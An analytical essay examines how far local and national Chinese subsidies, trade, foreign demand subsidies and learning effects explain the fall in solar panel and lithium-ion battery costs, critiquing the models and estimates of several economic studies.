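The case for innovation subsidies is harder to judge because all ten cities that offered them also subsidised production. The sums could also be small, as in Guilin, although Jiaxing offered 2 million yuan to a firm with a newly recognised national laboratory. Patents rose by about 190 per cent in those ten cities, compared with about 140 per cent in all the cities with production subsidies, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The researchers' conclusion that innovation subsidies give the best value therefore comes from their economic model.

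### From cities to the whole country

Local gains from subsidies need not add up to a national gain. Suppose two cities each have ten solar factories, and a subsidy in one attracts five factories from the other. The first city now has 15 and the second has five. A comparison of the two shows a gap of ten factories, all due to the subsidy, but the country still has 20.

The growth in neighbouring cities is evidence against this kind of shuffling, but a subsidy in Wuxi could still have taken business from a factory 1,000 kilometres away. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model of China's 358 cities and a single region representing the rest of the world. In each city, a planner spends a fixed budget on electricity from solar and coal, and buys the equipment from firms across China. The firms decide whether to enter the market, whether to pay for an innovation that lowers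 their costs, and whether to stay in business. Each then sets its price according to a formula that, for solar firms, amounts to:

price = 1.25 × (wage × transport cost × subsidy factor) / (productivity × innovation gain × shared knowledge)

The 1.25 is a fixed markup on the cost of each unit. A production subsidy lowers the subsidy factor below 1, so firms in one city can undercut those in another. The sales they take from rivals count as a loss to the other city. Shared knowledge, which grows with the share of firms that innovated in the previous year, benefits every city by lowering costs for its solar firms. The national effect depends on the balance between these losses and gains.

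The researchers took some of the model's values from earlier studies, such as the cost of transport between cities. They chose others so that the model would match the industry in 2004–06, before the first recorded subsidy. They did not know how much most cities had paid, so they searched for the subsidy rates that would make the model's cities respond roughly as the real ones had. The closest match was a production subsidy of 16 per cent of the cost of each unit, a demand subsidy of 8 per cent of the price of solar electricity, and an innovation subsidy of 12 per cent of the cost of innovating. They then ran the model again with no subsidies:

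| Modelled change, 2006–2020 | Without subsidies | With subsidies | Share attributed to subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of innovating firms | +270% | +570% | 45% |
| Solar revenue | +270% | +500% | 38% |
| Solar price | −25% | −50% | 50% |

The first two shares look slightly too low because the researchers appear to have divided the extra growth by the industry's size in 2020 instead of by its growth since 2006. Dividing by growth gives 53 per cent for innovation and 46 per cent for revenue, which brings all three shares close to a half.

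Production subsidies account for most of the effect in the model. Demand subsidies contribute little but also cost little. Spreading the same money evenly over all 358 cities would have achieved about as much as the actual distribution, which suggests that local officials did not choose especially well or badly.

### How far to trust the national figures

The weakest part of the calculation is that the researchers inferred the subsidies from their apparent effects. If cheap loans or free land arrived along with a production subsidy, the model attributes the resulting growth to a larger subsidy. As a partial check, firms' own accounts imply that solar firms received about 2 billion yuan in subsidies in 2010, compared with 3 billion in the model. That is reasonably close, since the accounts cover less than half of the industry's sales and leave out hidden support. But even 3 billion yuan is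 less than $500 million, far below the state-owned banks' $47 billion in credit lines for wind and solar firms. Credit lines are not subsidies, but continued lending to loss-making manufacturers may have mattered as much as the written subsidies, and the study does not measure it separately.

The scenario without subsidies also removes only the 78 local ones. Wuxi invested in Suntech six years before the first subsidy in the database, so even the years 2004–06, which the study treats as unsubsidised, include a leading firm that a city had paid to create. The scenario leaves national policies in place, and a comparison between cities cannot measure the effect of a policy that applies to all of them. From 2009, for example, Beijing's Golden Sun programme offered up to 50 per cent of the cost of solar projects connected to the grid and up to 70 per cent for those off it. In an earlier version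 of the paper, from 2024, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite an estimate that national and local governments spent at least $300 million on solar research between 2001 and 2015. The total effect of Chinese policy could therefore be larger than the effect of the local subsidies, even if the study overstates what those subsidies did.

Some of the model's inputs are also debatable. The researchers assume that an innovation makes a firm 5.8 per cent more productive. They take this number from the relationship between firms' patents and their later revenue, but in the model, a firm that became 5.8 per cent more productive while its rivals' productivity stayed the same would increase its revenue by about 25 per cent. Using a revenue figure for productivity might understate or overstate the benefits of innovation, because the relationship between patents and revenue may not be causal.

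The model's price is an index of what it costs to produce solar electricity with equipment from many firms, each making a slightly different product, so it is not quite the price of a panel. In the model, planners benefit from variety, so the index falls when more firms enter the market, even if none of them cuts its price. With the researchers' parameter values, doubling the number of otherwise identical firms lowers the index by about 16 per cent. Some variety is useful in practice, for example when a solar farm needs both panels and inverters, but doubling the number of brands does not in itself save a panel buyer 16 per cent.

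### Did the subsidies pay for themselves?

The researchers estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 including the value of lower carbon emissions. In a summary published in March 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues describe the $1.65 as a gain in welfare from cheaper energy and higher exports. In the paper's appendix, they define it more narrowly, as the increase in solar firms' revenue minus the fall in coal firms' revenue, divided by the cost of the subsidies.

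Revenue is a generous measure of benefit because it includes the cost of making the panels. The researchers do not subtract this cost because the money went to Chinese workers and suppliers. That would be right if those workers and materials would otherwise have been idle, but if they would have produced something else of similar value, most of the revenue is not a gain to the country. On this measure, a subsidy could pass the test even if it only led a firm to spend $1.65 making panels that it then sold for $1.65. The result shows that the subsidies generated a lot of revenue relative to their cost, but not that they made China richer.

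In the model, the value Chinese consumers got from electricity rose by 12 per cent. The researchers equate this to about 1.4 per cent of all consumption, because energy is only part of what people buy.

The same calculation supports the argument for innovation subsidies. The researchers model a case in which the total budget is unchanged, but subsidies cover about 75 per cent of the cost of innovation for every solar firm in China and the rest goes to production and demand. The return rises from $1.65 to $5.24 per dollar, and the gain to electricity consumers from 12 to 52 per cent. Innovation subsidies do so well because each firm's discoveries lower other firms' costs. If that spillover is half as strong, the consumers' gain falls to 27 per cent, which is still more than twice the gain from the actual subsidies. The advantage of innovation subsidies therefore seems more certain than its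 size. However, the modelled subsidy is six times the rate that the researchers inferred for real cities, and nobody knows whether firms could have found that many useful innovations to fund.

### Half of which price fall?

The researchers have described their main result on prices in several ways. The introduction to the 2025 version of the paper attributes half of the fall in "solar prices" to local subsidies, while the conclusion attributes almost two-fifths of the decline in the global cost of panels to Chinese policies. The March 2026 summary puts the share at about half of the "global price decline since 2004", but also calls the effect of the subsidies on the rest of the world an open question.

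The model has no separate world price because it assumes that nobody outside China makes solar equipment, so foreign buyers must pay the Chinese price plus transport. In reality, Japanese and German factories would probably have supplied some of the missing panels, which would have limited the rise in the world price. The estimate is therefore best read as applying to Chinese equipment. In July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues still listed the effect on the rest of the world as a next step.

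In the model, solar prices fall by 50 per cent between 2006 and 2020, but actual module prices fell by about 90 per cent. The model leaves out much of what drove the actual decline, including European feed-in tariffs and the end of the polysilicon shortage. Half of the modelled fall is therefore much less than half of the actual fall.

In the model, the 2020 price is 50 per cent of its 2006 level with the subsidies and 75 per cent without them, so solar equipment would have cost one and a half times as much without them. At that ratio, the actual 2019 module price of $0.38 per watt would have been about $0.57. The model does not support the larger estimate that subsidies caused half of the real 91 per cent fall in prices since 2004. In that case, a panel without subsidies would have cost about $2.30 per watt, six times the actual price.

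## What solar panels would have cost without large-scale Chinese manufacturing

When Banares-Sanchez and colleagues removed local subsidies from their model, China still had a solar industry, though a smaller one. That is only one of three situations people may have in mind when they ask what panels would have cost "without China":

- No Chinese subsidies. Chinese firms still buy German machinery and sell to European customers, but they must borrow and build on commercial terms.
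- No international trade in panels. China keeps its factories, but they supply only China, and every other country makes its own panels.
- No large Chinese industry. Manufacturers elsewhere compete for all the orders and trade freely with one another.

A household in Munich buying solar panels in 2012 would have had different options in each of three hypothetical scenarios. Without Chinese subsidies, it could still have bought Chinese panels, probably at a higher price. Without trade, it would have had to buy German ones. Without a Chinese industry, it could have bought the cheapest panels from Germany, Japan, Taiwan or the United States. The last scenario is the closest to the strong claim about China and the climate, but it is also the hardest to estimate because the answer depends on how fast other countries would have built additional factories.

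### What trade in panels saved

Helveston and colleagues calculated that a global market in solar modules saved buyers in the United States, Germany and China $67 billion between 2008 and 2020. It is easy to mistake this figure for China's contribution, but the comparison is with a world without trade. The researchers began with an equation for the price of a module in each country:

ln p = ln α + β ln q + γ ln s

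Here p is the price, q is cumulative installed capacity, s is the world price of polysilicon, α is a constant for the country, and β is the exponent in Wright's law with a minus sign.

They then calculated what prices would have been if each country had gradually stopped learning from the others. In this scenario, the experience available to a country grows each year by

(capacity installed at home) + (1 − λ) × (capacity installed abroad)

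The value of λ rises from 0.1 in the first year to 1 in the tenth, after which panels installed abroad do nothing to lower prices at home. The transition begins in 2006, or 2007 for China, and produces these results:

| Country | Module price in 2020, per watt | Price without trade | Saving from trade, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.42 | $0.88 | $24 billion |
| Germany | $0.36 | $0.65 | $7 billion |
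| China | $0.25 | $0.39 | $36 billion |

The 95 per cent range for the total saving is $50 billion to $84 billion. More than half of the saving went to Chinese buyers because, in the model, panels installed in Germany and America also made Chinese panels cheaper. The total therefore does not measure China's contribution alone. American buyers would have lost the benefit of German, Japanese and Italian experience as well as Chinese. At the US learning rate of 26 per cent, the gap between the two American prices implies that US manufacturers would have had only about a fifth of the world's experience to draw on. They would have had much more if only Chinese factories had been missing.

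The equation also assigns each panel to the country where it was installed, so a panel made in Wuxi and mounted in Seville counts as Spanish experience. The method therefore cannot isolate the contribution of Chinese factories.

The $67 billion figure is uncertain even as an estimate of the value of trade. Helveston and colleagues assume that each country would have installed as many panels at the higher prices. In practice, buyers would have bought fewer, so their loss would have been smaller than the price gap multiplied by actual sales. But lower sales would have slowed learning and raised prices further. The researchers add that they may have overstated the savings if American and German factories could have grown as large as Chinese ones, and understated them by ignoring the cost of building whole supply chains in each country.

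A bigger problem is that they attribute the whole fall in prices, apart from the effect of silicon, to experience. If experience explained only half of it, as Lafond and colleagues found for American war production, the US price in 2020 would have been about 44 per cent higher, rather than 107 per cent higher, without trade.

A similar retreat from trade between 2020 and 2030 would have a smaller effect, because every country would start with the world's experience up to 2020. Modules in 2030 would cost about 20 per cent more than with global trade if installation followed recent trends, and 25–30 per cent more if countries installed enough to meet climate targets. This would cost buyers in the three countries $15 billion in the first case and $29 billion in the second.

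*Author Correction* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2023) lowered the paper's assumption for US solar power by 2030 in the climate-target case from 628 GW to 411 GW. Less installation at home means less learning without trade, so the top of the price range rose from 25 to 30 per cent. It also means fewer panels to buy, so the estimated saving fell from $36 billion to $29 billion. The $67 billion estimate for 2008–2020 did not change. Reports from 2022 may give the earlier figures.

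Actual trade barriers have been much easier to avoid than those in the model. Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, found that US tariffs raised American panel prices relative to other markets, but that manufacturers moved production to countries the tariffs did not cover. The tariffs benefited American manufacturers a little, but the losses to consumers and the environment were larger.

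### Who else would have built the factories?

Between 2006 and 2013, the world solar market grew eighteen-fold and China's share of cell production rose from 14 to 60 per cent, according to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (Hart, 2020), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. These figures imply that production outside China grew about eightfold, or 35 per cent a year, even though Chinese competition was driving many firms out of business. To supply the whole market without China, other countries would have had to increase production 21-fold, or 54 per cent a year. The true requirement would have been lower, because panels would have been more expensive and fewer would have been sold.

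Firms in several other countries could have attempted large-scale manufacturing. Japan had Sharp, and Germany had Q-Cells, a new manufacturer that had already expanded quickly. Taiwanese companies, First Solar of the United States and Hanwha Q Cells of South Korea were among the world's ten biggest manufacturers in both 2015 and 2019. German engineering companies would have sold production lines to any of them. Money was also available, at least before the financial crisis. US investors put about $7 billion into Chinese solar firms between December 2005 and the end of 2007.

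After the crisis, few governments outside China were willing to finance the industry on the same scale. Local state-owned banks in China lent Suntech alone $3.7 billion at low interest between 2005 and 2012. The US government's tax credit for solar factories reached its limit in 2010 after paying out $800 million. Evergreen Solar, an American manufacturer, closed its Massachusetts plant in 2011 and moved production to Wuhan. There, Evergreen and its local government partners borrowed two-thirds of the cost of a factory from state-owned banks, with no payments due until 2015. Massachusetts had lent Evergreen less than 5 per cent of the cost of its American factory.

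These examples probably understate how much other countries would have built. Lenders in 2011 were judging firms that had to compete with large volumes of cheap Chinese panels. Without those panels, factories in Massachusetts and Saxony would have been more profitable, and commercial banks might have financed more of them.

Comparing manufacturing costs gives a rough idea of how much more the panels might have cost. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that a Chinese module in 2012 was about 20 per cent cheaper than an American one, so the American one cost about 25 per cent more. They attributed a sixth of the gap to subsidies and the rest to larger factories and better supply chains. Hart objects that separating these causes is meaningless, because Chinese firms could not have built such large factories without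 state credit and a protected home market.

Hart is right that subsidies paid for some of the scale, but an estimate of costs without a Chinese industry should include the whole gap, whatever its cause. The extra cost could have been smaller than that gap, because American factories would have had more customers and could have grown larger, or bigger, because American manufacturers in 2012 were already benefiting from materials and machinery that Chinese demand had made cheaper. An extra cost of about a quarter in 2012 is therefore only a reasonable guess.

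### The customers' share of the credit

The foreign subsidies that paid for China's early exports had a long history. Japan made solar power a research priority in the 1980s and subsidised installation in the 1990s. Germany then took the lead in subsidising solar power, and its capacity grew more than 38-fold between 2000 and 2006. Hart, drawing on Nemet's later history of the industry, gives Australia, Germany and the United States more credit than the Chinese government for the early success of Chinese firms.

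*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimated how much these demand subsidies mattered, using a model of 15 manufacturers that made about 70 per cent of the world's conventional silicon panels between 2010 and 2015. The firms compete by choosing how many panels to sell in each market. They can also pay a fixed cost, which Gerarden puts at about $109 million, to make their panels more efficient and so cheaper per watt. Because this cost does not depend on how many panels a firm sells, higher demand makes the improvement more worthwhile.

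Without demand subsidies, buyers would have installed 51 per cent less solar capacity over those six years, even if manufacturing costs had fallen as they did. German and Japanese subsidies each account for about a quarter of that difference. When Gerarden also allows for weaker innovation, installation would have been 78 per cent lower and the price would have fallen only a third as much as it did. Actual prices fell by about 75 per cent, so a panel that started at $2 a watt would have ended at around $1.50 instead of $0.50.

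The increase from 51 to 78 per cent depends on a strong assumption. Gerarden directly models only improvements in efficiency, which explain between 3 and 32 per cent of the fall in costs, and assumes that demand subsidies affected all other cost reductions in the same proportion. Without this assumption, allowing for innovation raises the estimated economic benefit of the subsidies by only 4 per cent. The assumption is plausible for larger factories, since firms build them when they expect more sales, but less so for cheap polysilicon, whose price was already falling from its 2008 peak.

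German subsidies encouraged innovation that led people to install more solar capacity, and 86 per cent of that extra capacity was outside Germany. The estimates for all subsidies also include China's own feed-in tariff, so they do not measure foreign help to China alone.

Demand subsidies and Chinese factories reinforced each other, so subtracting the effect of subsidies from the total fall in prices does not give China's contribution. Subsidised customers gave firms a reason to build factories, and the factories let governments get more panels for each euro of subsidy. Suppose, for illustration, that removing either the subsidies or the factories would have reduced the fall in prices by two-thirds. The two effects would then add up to more than the whole fall. Any estimate of China's effect therefore needs an assumption about what German, Japanese and American policy would have been without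 Chinese factories. If those governments had kept paying for solar power, they would have attracted other manufacturers. If high prices had led them to give up, the loss of Chinese factories would have been much more damaging.

### Did cheap silicon crowd out something better?

Hart argues that the growth of China's solar industry may have prevented panels from becoming even cheaper. Before China's rise, many firms were developing thin-film panels, which use a thin layer of semiconductor instead of slices of silicon crystal. They were less efficient than silicon panels, but engineers expected them to be cheaper to make. Thin film passed 10 per cent of the world market in 2007, and some analysts predicted 25 or 30 per cent within five years, but by 2012 its share was back in single digits. Of 34 thin-film start-ups in one study of the industry, 27 had left the business by 2015.

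The most successful thin-film material was cadmium telluride, made mainly by First Solar. In Hart's data, it cost about half as much per watt as silicon in 2006, even though silicon manufacturers had produced nearly 200 times as much. Silicon matched its cost in 2014. Hart also modelled a scenario in which cadmium telluride held 10 per cent of the market from 2007 and both technologies had a learning rate of 20 per cent. In that scenario, cadmium telluride would have been 80 per cent cheaper than silicon by 2016.

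This result follows almost entirely from the starting assumptions. If cadmium telluride held a steady tenth of the market, its cumulative output would rise from one two-hundredth of silicon's to about one-ninth. Its output would therefore double about four and a half more times than silicon's, reducing its relative cost to 0.8^4.5, or 37 per cent, of its starting value. Since it started at half the cost of silicon, it would end at about 18 per cent of silicon's cost.

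Another of Hart's scenarios shows why this is not convincing. It adds a second company that makes as many cadmium telluride panels as First Solar did, and the material again ends up about 80 per cent cheaper than silicon. But doubling output from 2007 can at most double cumulative production, which lowers the cost by no more than 20 per cent. Most of the advantage must come from assuming a 20 per cent learning rate for silicon, which makes its cost fall more slowly than it actually did. When Hart raises silicon's learning rate to 40 per cent, cadmium telluride is only about 15 per cent cheaper in 2016 with the second company, and silicon is 20 per cent cheaper in the version where cadmium telluride has 5 per cent of the market.

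Thin film also had problems that China did not cause. The polysilicon shortage had made it look unusually attractive, and it lost that advantage when polysilicon prices collapsed. Banks became reluctant to finance unfamiliar designs after the financial crisis. Tellurium is rare, cadmium is toxic, and only First Solar mastered large-scale production. Helveston and colleagues point out that many industries settle on one design as they mature, with or without government intervention. They consider it debatable whether Chinese policy crowded out the alternatives.

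Hart's argument for variety holds up better against these objections than the numbers do. Investors had little reason to test a new design if silicon panels were selling below cost, so nobody knows how cheap the alternatives could have become. The Jain Family Institute's *A Tale of Two Solar Technologies* (2024) suggests that US tariffs on imported panels may later have helped thin film expand, though research on the tariffs finds that they slowed solar adoption overall. Hart acknowledges a similar trade-off, since prices might have fallen more slowly in the 2010s if China had subsidised less.

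### Research outside China

The number of solar patents protected in the United States, Europe and Japan peaked in 2010, then fell below its level at the start of China's expansion. Patents from Japanese and German inventors fell by more than 90 per cent in under five years. Chinese inventors did not make up for this decline. They received less than 4 per cent of these patents between 2001 and 2015, although they filed many more in China.

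In *The Power of Industrial Policy*, Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) tested whether Chinese competition caused part of the decline. They examined 5,774 firms that filed solar patents between 2000 and 2009. They had no sales figures for each market, so they inferred where a firm expected to sell from the countries where it sought patents. They counted a firm as highly exposed if it patented mainly in countries where Chinese firms also sought many patents, such as Germany, and as less exposed if it patented mainly in countries where Chinese firms sought few, such as Austria. From 2013 onwards, the more exposed firms consistently filed fewer patents relative to the others. The result also holds for patents filed in at least two jurisdictions, and when they compare firms within the same country, although the difference then appears later.

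The researchers call the paper preliminary and ask readers not to cite its numerical results, so only the direction of its findings is useful for now. They also doubt that China was the only cause of the decline. Cheap shale gas, for example, reduced the incentive to develop other energy sources, especially in the early years.

They then built a model to weigh this lost research against the benefit of cheaper panels. Its two regions are China and the United States, which stands in for the rest of the world. Each region has a fixed number of scientists, who work on either solar power or other energy. In the model, Chinese subsidies first increase the use of solar power. In the long run, though, solar technology is less advanced than it would have been without them, the switch to solar takes longer, and more carbon dioxide accumulates in the air.

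This reversal would undermine the strong claim if it were correct, but it depends on American scientists being more productive than Chinese ones. In the model, the subsidies move solar research from America to China, where the same effort produces less progress. The researchers estimated the productivity gap from data on the industry's early years and kept it constant. They acknowledge that the gap has probably changed, and that the long-run effect could be positive if China caught up fast enough. The model also leaves out German, Japanese and Korean research. Its result is best understood as showing that subsidies could delay the switch to solar power, since the evidence that they did is weak.

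Research on European firms complicates even the finding about patents. *Adapting to competition* (Andres, 2024) studied 10,137 firms in 15 EU countries. An earlier version, *Was the trade war justified?*, reports that firms facing more import competition from China innovated more, and that firms with a large stock of past innovations became less innovative in the years after the EU's tariffs. A later summary, *How China's rise has shaped innovation and exit among European solar firms* (Andres, 2025), concludes that Chinese competition put many firms out of business but led some of the survivors to innovate more.

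The two sets of findings may be compatible. If ten firms each file two patents a year, and then six close while the other four double their output, the survivors look more innovative but the total falls from 20 to 16. Gentile and colleagues appear to keep every firm in their data for the whole period, so a firm that goes bankrupt counts as filing no patents afterwards. That suits a study of the world's total research, whereas the survivors' response is more informative about how competition affects a firm still in business.

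Neither result shows how much cheaper panels would have become if the lost research had continued. Patents vary greatly in value, and many manufacturing improvements are never patented. The fall in foreign patenting is a good reason to reduce estimates of the long-run benefit of Chinese manufacturing, but nobody has shown that the lost research outweighs the immediate fall in prices.

### How many years of delay?

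For the climate, the timing of cheap panels matters as well as their price. Wright's law can be used to estimate how much later they would have arrived without a large Chinese industry. Suppose the world had made only half as many panels in total by a certain date. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, losing that one doubling of cumulative output would make panels 25 per cent more expensive (1/0.8 = 1.25). If cumulative output doubles every three years, the world would reach the lower cost three years late.

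This is arithmetic and not an estimate of what would have happened, because the loss of half the output is an assumption. China's 80 per cent share of production does not show how much output would have disappeared, since other countries would have made some of those panels. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Share of cumulative output remaining | Extra cost at a 20% learning rate | Delay if output doubles every three years | Delay if output doubles every two years |
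|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 25% | 3 years | 2 years |
| 25% | 56% | 6 years | 4 years |

Installed capacity doubled about every two years between 2004 and 2019, so the last column fits the period of China's rise better. The learning rate affects the extra cost but not the delay. At a learning rate of 28 per cent, losing half the output would make panels 39 per cent more expensive, but the world would still need only one more doubling to catch up.

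The delay would be shorter if some of the fall in costs came from progress unrelated to solar production. If experience caused half of the fall, losing half the output would raise costs by about 12 per cent and delay the fall by 18 months, assuming output doubles every three years.

It would be longer if high prices slowed the growth of the industry. Most of Gerarden's estimates imply that a 1 per cent rise in panel prices reduces sales by between 1.3 and 2.5 per cent, so a 25 per cent rise would reduce the capacity sold by between 25 and 43 per cent. Lower sales each year would leave manufacturers with less experience the next year, and the gap could widen until other countries built the missing factories.

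## How battery costs fell and what Chinese policy contributed

Battery prices fell about as steeply as solar prices, but Chinese manufacturers took the lead much later in batteries than in solar. More than 20 years after lithium-ion cells went on sale, Japanese and Korean companies could still make them more cheaply than Chinese companies, and by then most of the fall in price had already happened. How much of the fall China caused therefore depends on the period considered.

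### What goes into the cost of a cell

Cells make up 70–80 per cent of the cost of an electric car's battery pack, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF cited in *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). The rest is mostly casing, wiring and electronics.

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, calculated that the cost of making a standard cylindrical cell fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to about $210 in the early 2010s, in 2018 dollars. The cell is 18 millimetres across and 65 long, a type used in laptops.

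The cathode was the largest expense in both periods. Its cost depends on the price of its active material and on how much energy each kilogram stores. In the late 1990s the material cost $87 a kilogram, and each kilowatt-hour of storage needed about 2.7 kilograms after losses, which cost $235. By the early 2010s the price had fallen to $40 a kilogram and each kilowatt-hour needed about 1.75 kilograms, which cost $70. Part of the fall in price came from replacing some of the cobalt with cheaper metals.

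Higher energy density, meaning more energy in the same space, also reduced the cost of the other parts per kilowatt-hour. The cost of the metal can and its fittings fell by only 16 per cent, from 56 cents per cell to 47. But each cell held about twice as much energy, so the cost of these parts per kilowatt-hour fell by 60 per cent.

The typical factory grew from 27 million cells a year to 120 million. That growth cut the cost of labour, power and machinery per cell by more than a third, according to the researchers' scaling rule.

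Yield matters because a scrapped cell wastes the materials in it. Barwick and colleagues give the example of Tesla and Panasonic's Nevada factory, which opened in 2017 and at first scrapped 80–90 per cent of its output. A factory that scraps 85 per cent of its cells uses the materials for nearly seven cells to sell one. Tesla and Panasonic took years to cut the scrap rate to 15 per cent.

Ziegler and colleagues split the fall in cost among these causes with the method that Kavlak and colleagues had used for solar modules:

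| Cause of the fall in cell cost, late 1990s to early 2010s | Share |
|---|---|
| More charge stored in the same space | 38% |
| Cheaper materials and parts other than the cathode | 21% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Lower labour, power and machinery costs, partly from larger factories | 14% |
| Fuller use of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Higher yields | 2% |
| Larger area of metal foil and separator | −2.5% |

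The contribution of labour, power and machinery is the least certain, and could be from 1 to 26 per cent. Storing more charge remains the biggest cause of the fall in costs under all the assumptions tested.

### Research for laptops and phones

Ziegler and colleagues attribute 54 per cent of the fall in battery costs to research and development, 30 per cent to economies of scale, only 2 per cent to learning-by-doing, and the other 14 per cent to causes such as changes in metal prices. Chemistry and materials science accounted for more than nine-tenths of the contribution from research. According to MIT News, much of the investment in research came after lithium-ion batteries were on sale.

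Learning-by-doing includes only better yields, as in the solar study by Kavlak and colleagues. Work on a trial production line counts as research, so an engineer's improvement to a coating process there would too, even if the idea came from years of running the main factory.

Japanese companies made many of the early cells, and their laboratories and factories worked closely together. Laptop makers would pay more for a battery that lasted longer without being bigger, and fitting more energy into a cell of the same size also lowered the cost per kilowatt-hour more than any other change. Electronics firms therefore had good reason to pay for this research long before electric cars sold in large numbers. Samsung and LG of South Korea, which made phones and computers, also became major battery manufacturers.

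The study does not estimate how much each country contributed, but Chinese policy probably had little to do with most of the improvement it measures, because Chinese firms were still behind their Japanese and Korean rivals at the end of the period it covers.

### The turn to iron phosphate

Chinese manufacturers later cut costs by giving up some energy density. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes do not need nickel or cobalt, which are expensive, but they store less energy per kilogram than cathodes made with those metals. If LFP stored, say, a quarter less energy per kilogram, a kilowatt-hour would need a third more of it. The cathode would still be cheaper if LFP cost less than three-quarters as much per kilogram as the material it replaced. Extra casing and foil for the bulkier battery would offset some of the saving.

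This trade-off works well where weight and space matter little, as in a battery beside a solar farm. LFP also tolerates heat better, which makes fires less likely. BYD and other Chinese carmakers also adopted it for cars, accepting a shorter range for a lower price. Barwick and colleagues report that LFP's share of the world market for car batteries rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2023.

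The shift helped to lower average pack prices by 8 per cent in 2025, even though battery metals became more expensive, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Overcapacity and fierce competition also contributed, so some of the fall may reflect lower profit margins.

American researchers described LFP in the 1990s, so China's contribution was to manufacture it cheaply and in bulk. Few other countries did, though they could have. Nobody seems to have estimated how much later cheap LFP batteries would have arrived without Chinese firms. Ziegler and colleagues excluded LFP prices from their calculation because they were studying cells with high energy density, and Barwick and colleagues used data that end in 2020, just before the use of LFP grew rapidly.

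### Working out battery costs from car prices

Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from the prices of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids. Their data cover 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, with about 95 per cent of world sales, and record which company supplied the battery for each model. They treat the price of a car as a sum of four parts:

price = battery cost + cost of the rest of the car + battery maker's margin + carmaker's margin

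The calculation runs as follows, with figures from the January 2025 version of the paper:

1. Estimate the carmaker's margin from how buyers respond to prices. On average, a 1 per cent rise in a model's price cut its sales by about 3.5 per cent. A company that sold only one model would then make the most profit with a margin of 1/3.5, or about 29 per cent of the price. The full calculation allows for companies with several models.
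2. Estimate the battery maker's margin from a model of bargaining between the two companies. Battery makers turned out to be the weaker side, with a margin of about $117 per kilowatt-hour. CATL's own accounts give an average of $83.
3. Subtract both margins, which leaves the cost of making the car and its battery. Comparing cars with different sizes of battery, while allowing for their size, power and brand, shows how much of the cost comes from each kilowatt-hour.
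4. Measure how that cost changed as each battery supplier's cumulative production grew. The researchers allowed for battery chemistry, factory size, the price of materials, the carmaker's own experience and steady progress across the industry.

The last step has the same problem as studies of Wright's law in solar power, because a supplier with low costs wins more orders and so gains more experience. The researchers therefore used differences in experience that resulted from government policy. Norway, for instance, subsidised electric cars more generously than any other country in the data. A battery maker whose customers sold many cars there would gain experience faster than an equally efficient rival whose customers did not. If the first company's costs then fell faster, experience was probably the reason.

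The latest version of Barwick and colleagues' paper puts the learning rate at 9.2 per cent, up from 7.5 per cent in the January 2025 version. A draft presented in November 2024 had 8.6 per cent, according to *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024), a seminar notice from the university's energy policy institute, EPIC. The changes suggest the exact number is uncertain, but all three estimates are far below the 20–28 per cent in industry studies that make less allowance for other causes. In the January version, leaving out industry-wide progress, factory size and carmakers' experience raised the estimate from 7.5 to 13 per cent.

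Even a low learning rate can have a large effect on an industry that starts small. If a supplier's cumulative production grew a hundredfold, it would double about 6.6 times, and at 9.2 per cent per doubling, the part of its costs that depends on experience would fall by 47 per cent. In the revised results, learning accounts for 42 per cent of the fall in battery costs over the period and industry-wide progress for 34 per cent, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary by Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). This is fairly close to the even split between experience and time that Lafond and colleagues found in American war production.

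The 42 per cent and the 2 per cent that Ziegler and colleagues attribute to learning can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Barwick and colleagues count any saving that follows from a supplier's own past production, including better-tuned machines and cheaper purchasing as well as less scrap. They also study a later period, when companies were quickly expanding production of car batteries.

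The estimated learning rate changes little under different assumptions about bargaining, which affect the estimated level of battery costs much more. Adding each supplier's patents to the analysis also makes almost no difference. The method cannot determine the level of battery costs by itself, so that level is set to match BloombergNEF's price for 2014.

The method also cannot measure learning that spreads around the world, a more important gap for judging China's role. Global experience grew so closely in step with time that the researchers could not separate their effects. For rivals in the same country, they estimated that a competitor's experience was worth only about 4 per cent as much as a company's own, with a wide margin of error. If machinery suppliers learned something from working with Chinese factories that later helped a Korean factory, the study would count the benefit as industry-wide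 progress.

### What subsidies added

Subsidies and learning strengthen each other. Subsidies increase sales of electric cars, and battery makers' costs fall as they gain experience. Cars then become cheaper, which attracts buyers who would not have bought one for the subsidy alone.

In the revised estimates that SCCEI reports, buyers in the 13 countries would have bought about 3 million electric cars between 2013 and 2020 without subsidies or learning. Subsidies alone would have added 0.83 million and learning alone 2.83 million, but together they added 6.06 million. Some learning would have taken place without subsidies, so removing every country's subsidies would have cut sales from about 9 million cars to 5.8 million, or by 36 per cent.

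Barwick and colleagues also estimated what each region's subsidies did for the rest of the world. They added up the benefits to car buyers and the profits of carmakers and battery makers, then subtracted the cost of the subsidies. Environmental benefits are not included:

| Subsidies, 2013–2020 | Cost, billion dollars | Net gain worldwide, billion dollars | Share of gain kept at home |
|---|---|---|---|
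| United States and Canada | 13.1 | 16.5 | 49% |
| Europe | 16.4 | 11.6 | 26% |
| China | 22.3 | 32.3 | 93% |

(SCCEI attributes the American subsidies to the Inflation Reduction Act, but that law dates from 2022.)

American and European cars mostly used Japanese and Korean batteries. When an American subsidy gave Panasonic more orders, its costs fell, which also benefited Europeans who bought cars with Panasonic batteries. Japanese and Korean battery makers received 28 per cent of the gain from American subsidies. Chinese cars used mainly Chinese batteries, and China exported few cars or batteries, so only about $2.4 billion of the gain from Chinese subsidies went to other countries.

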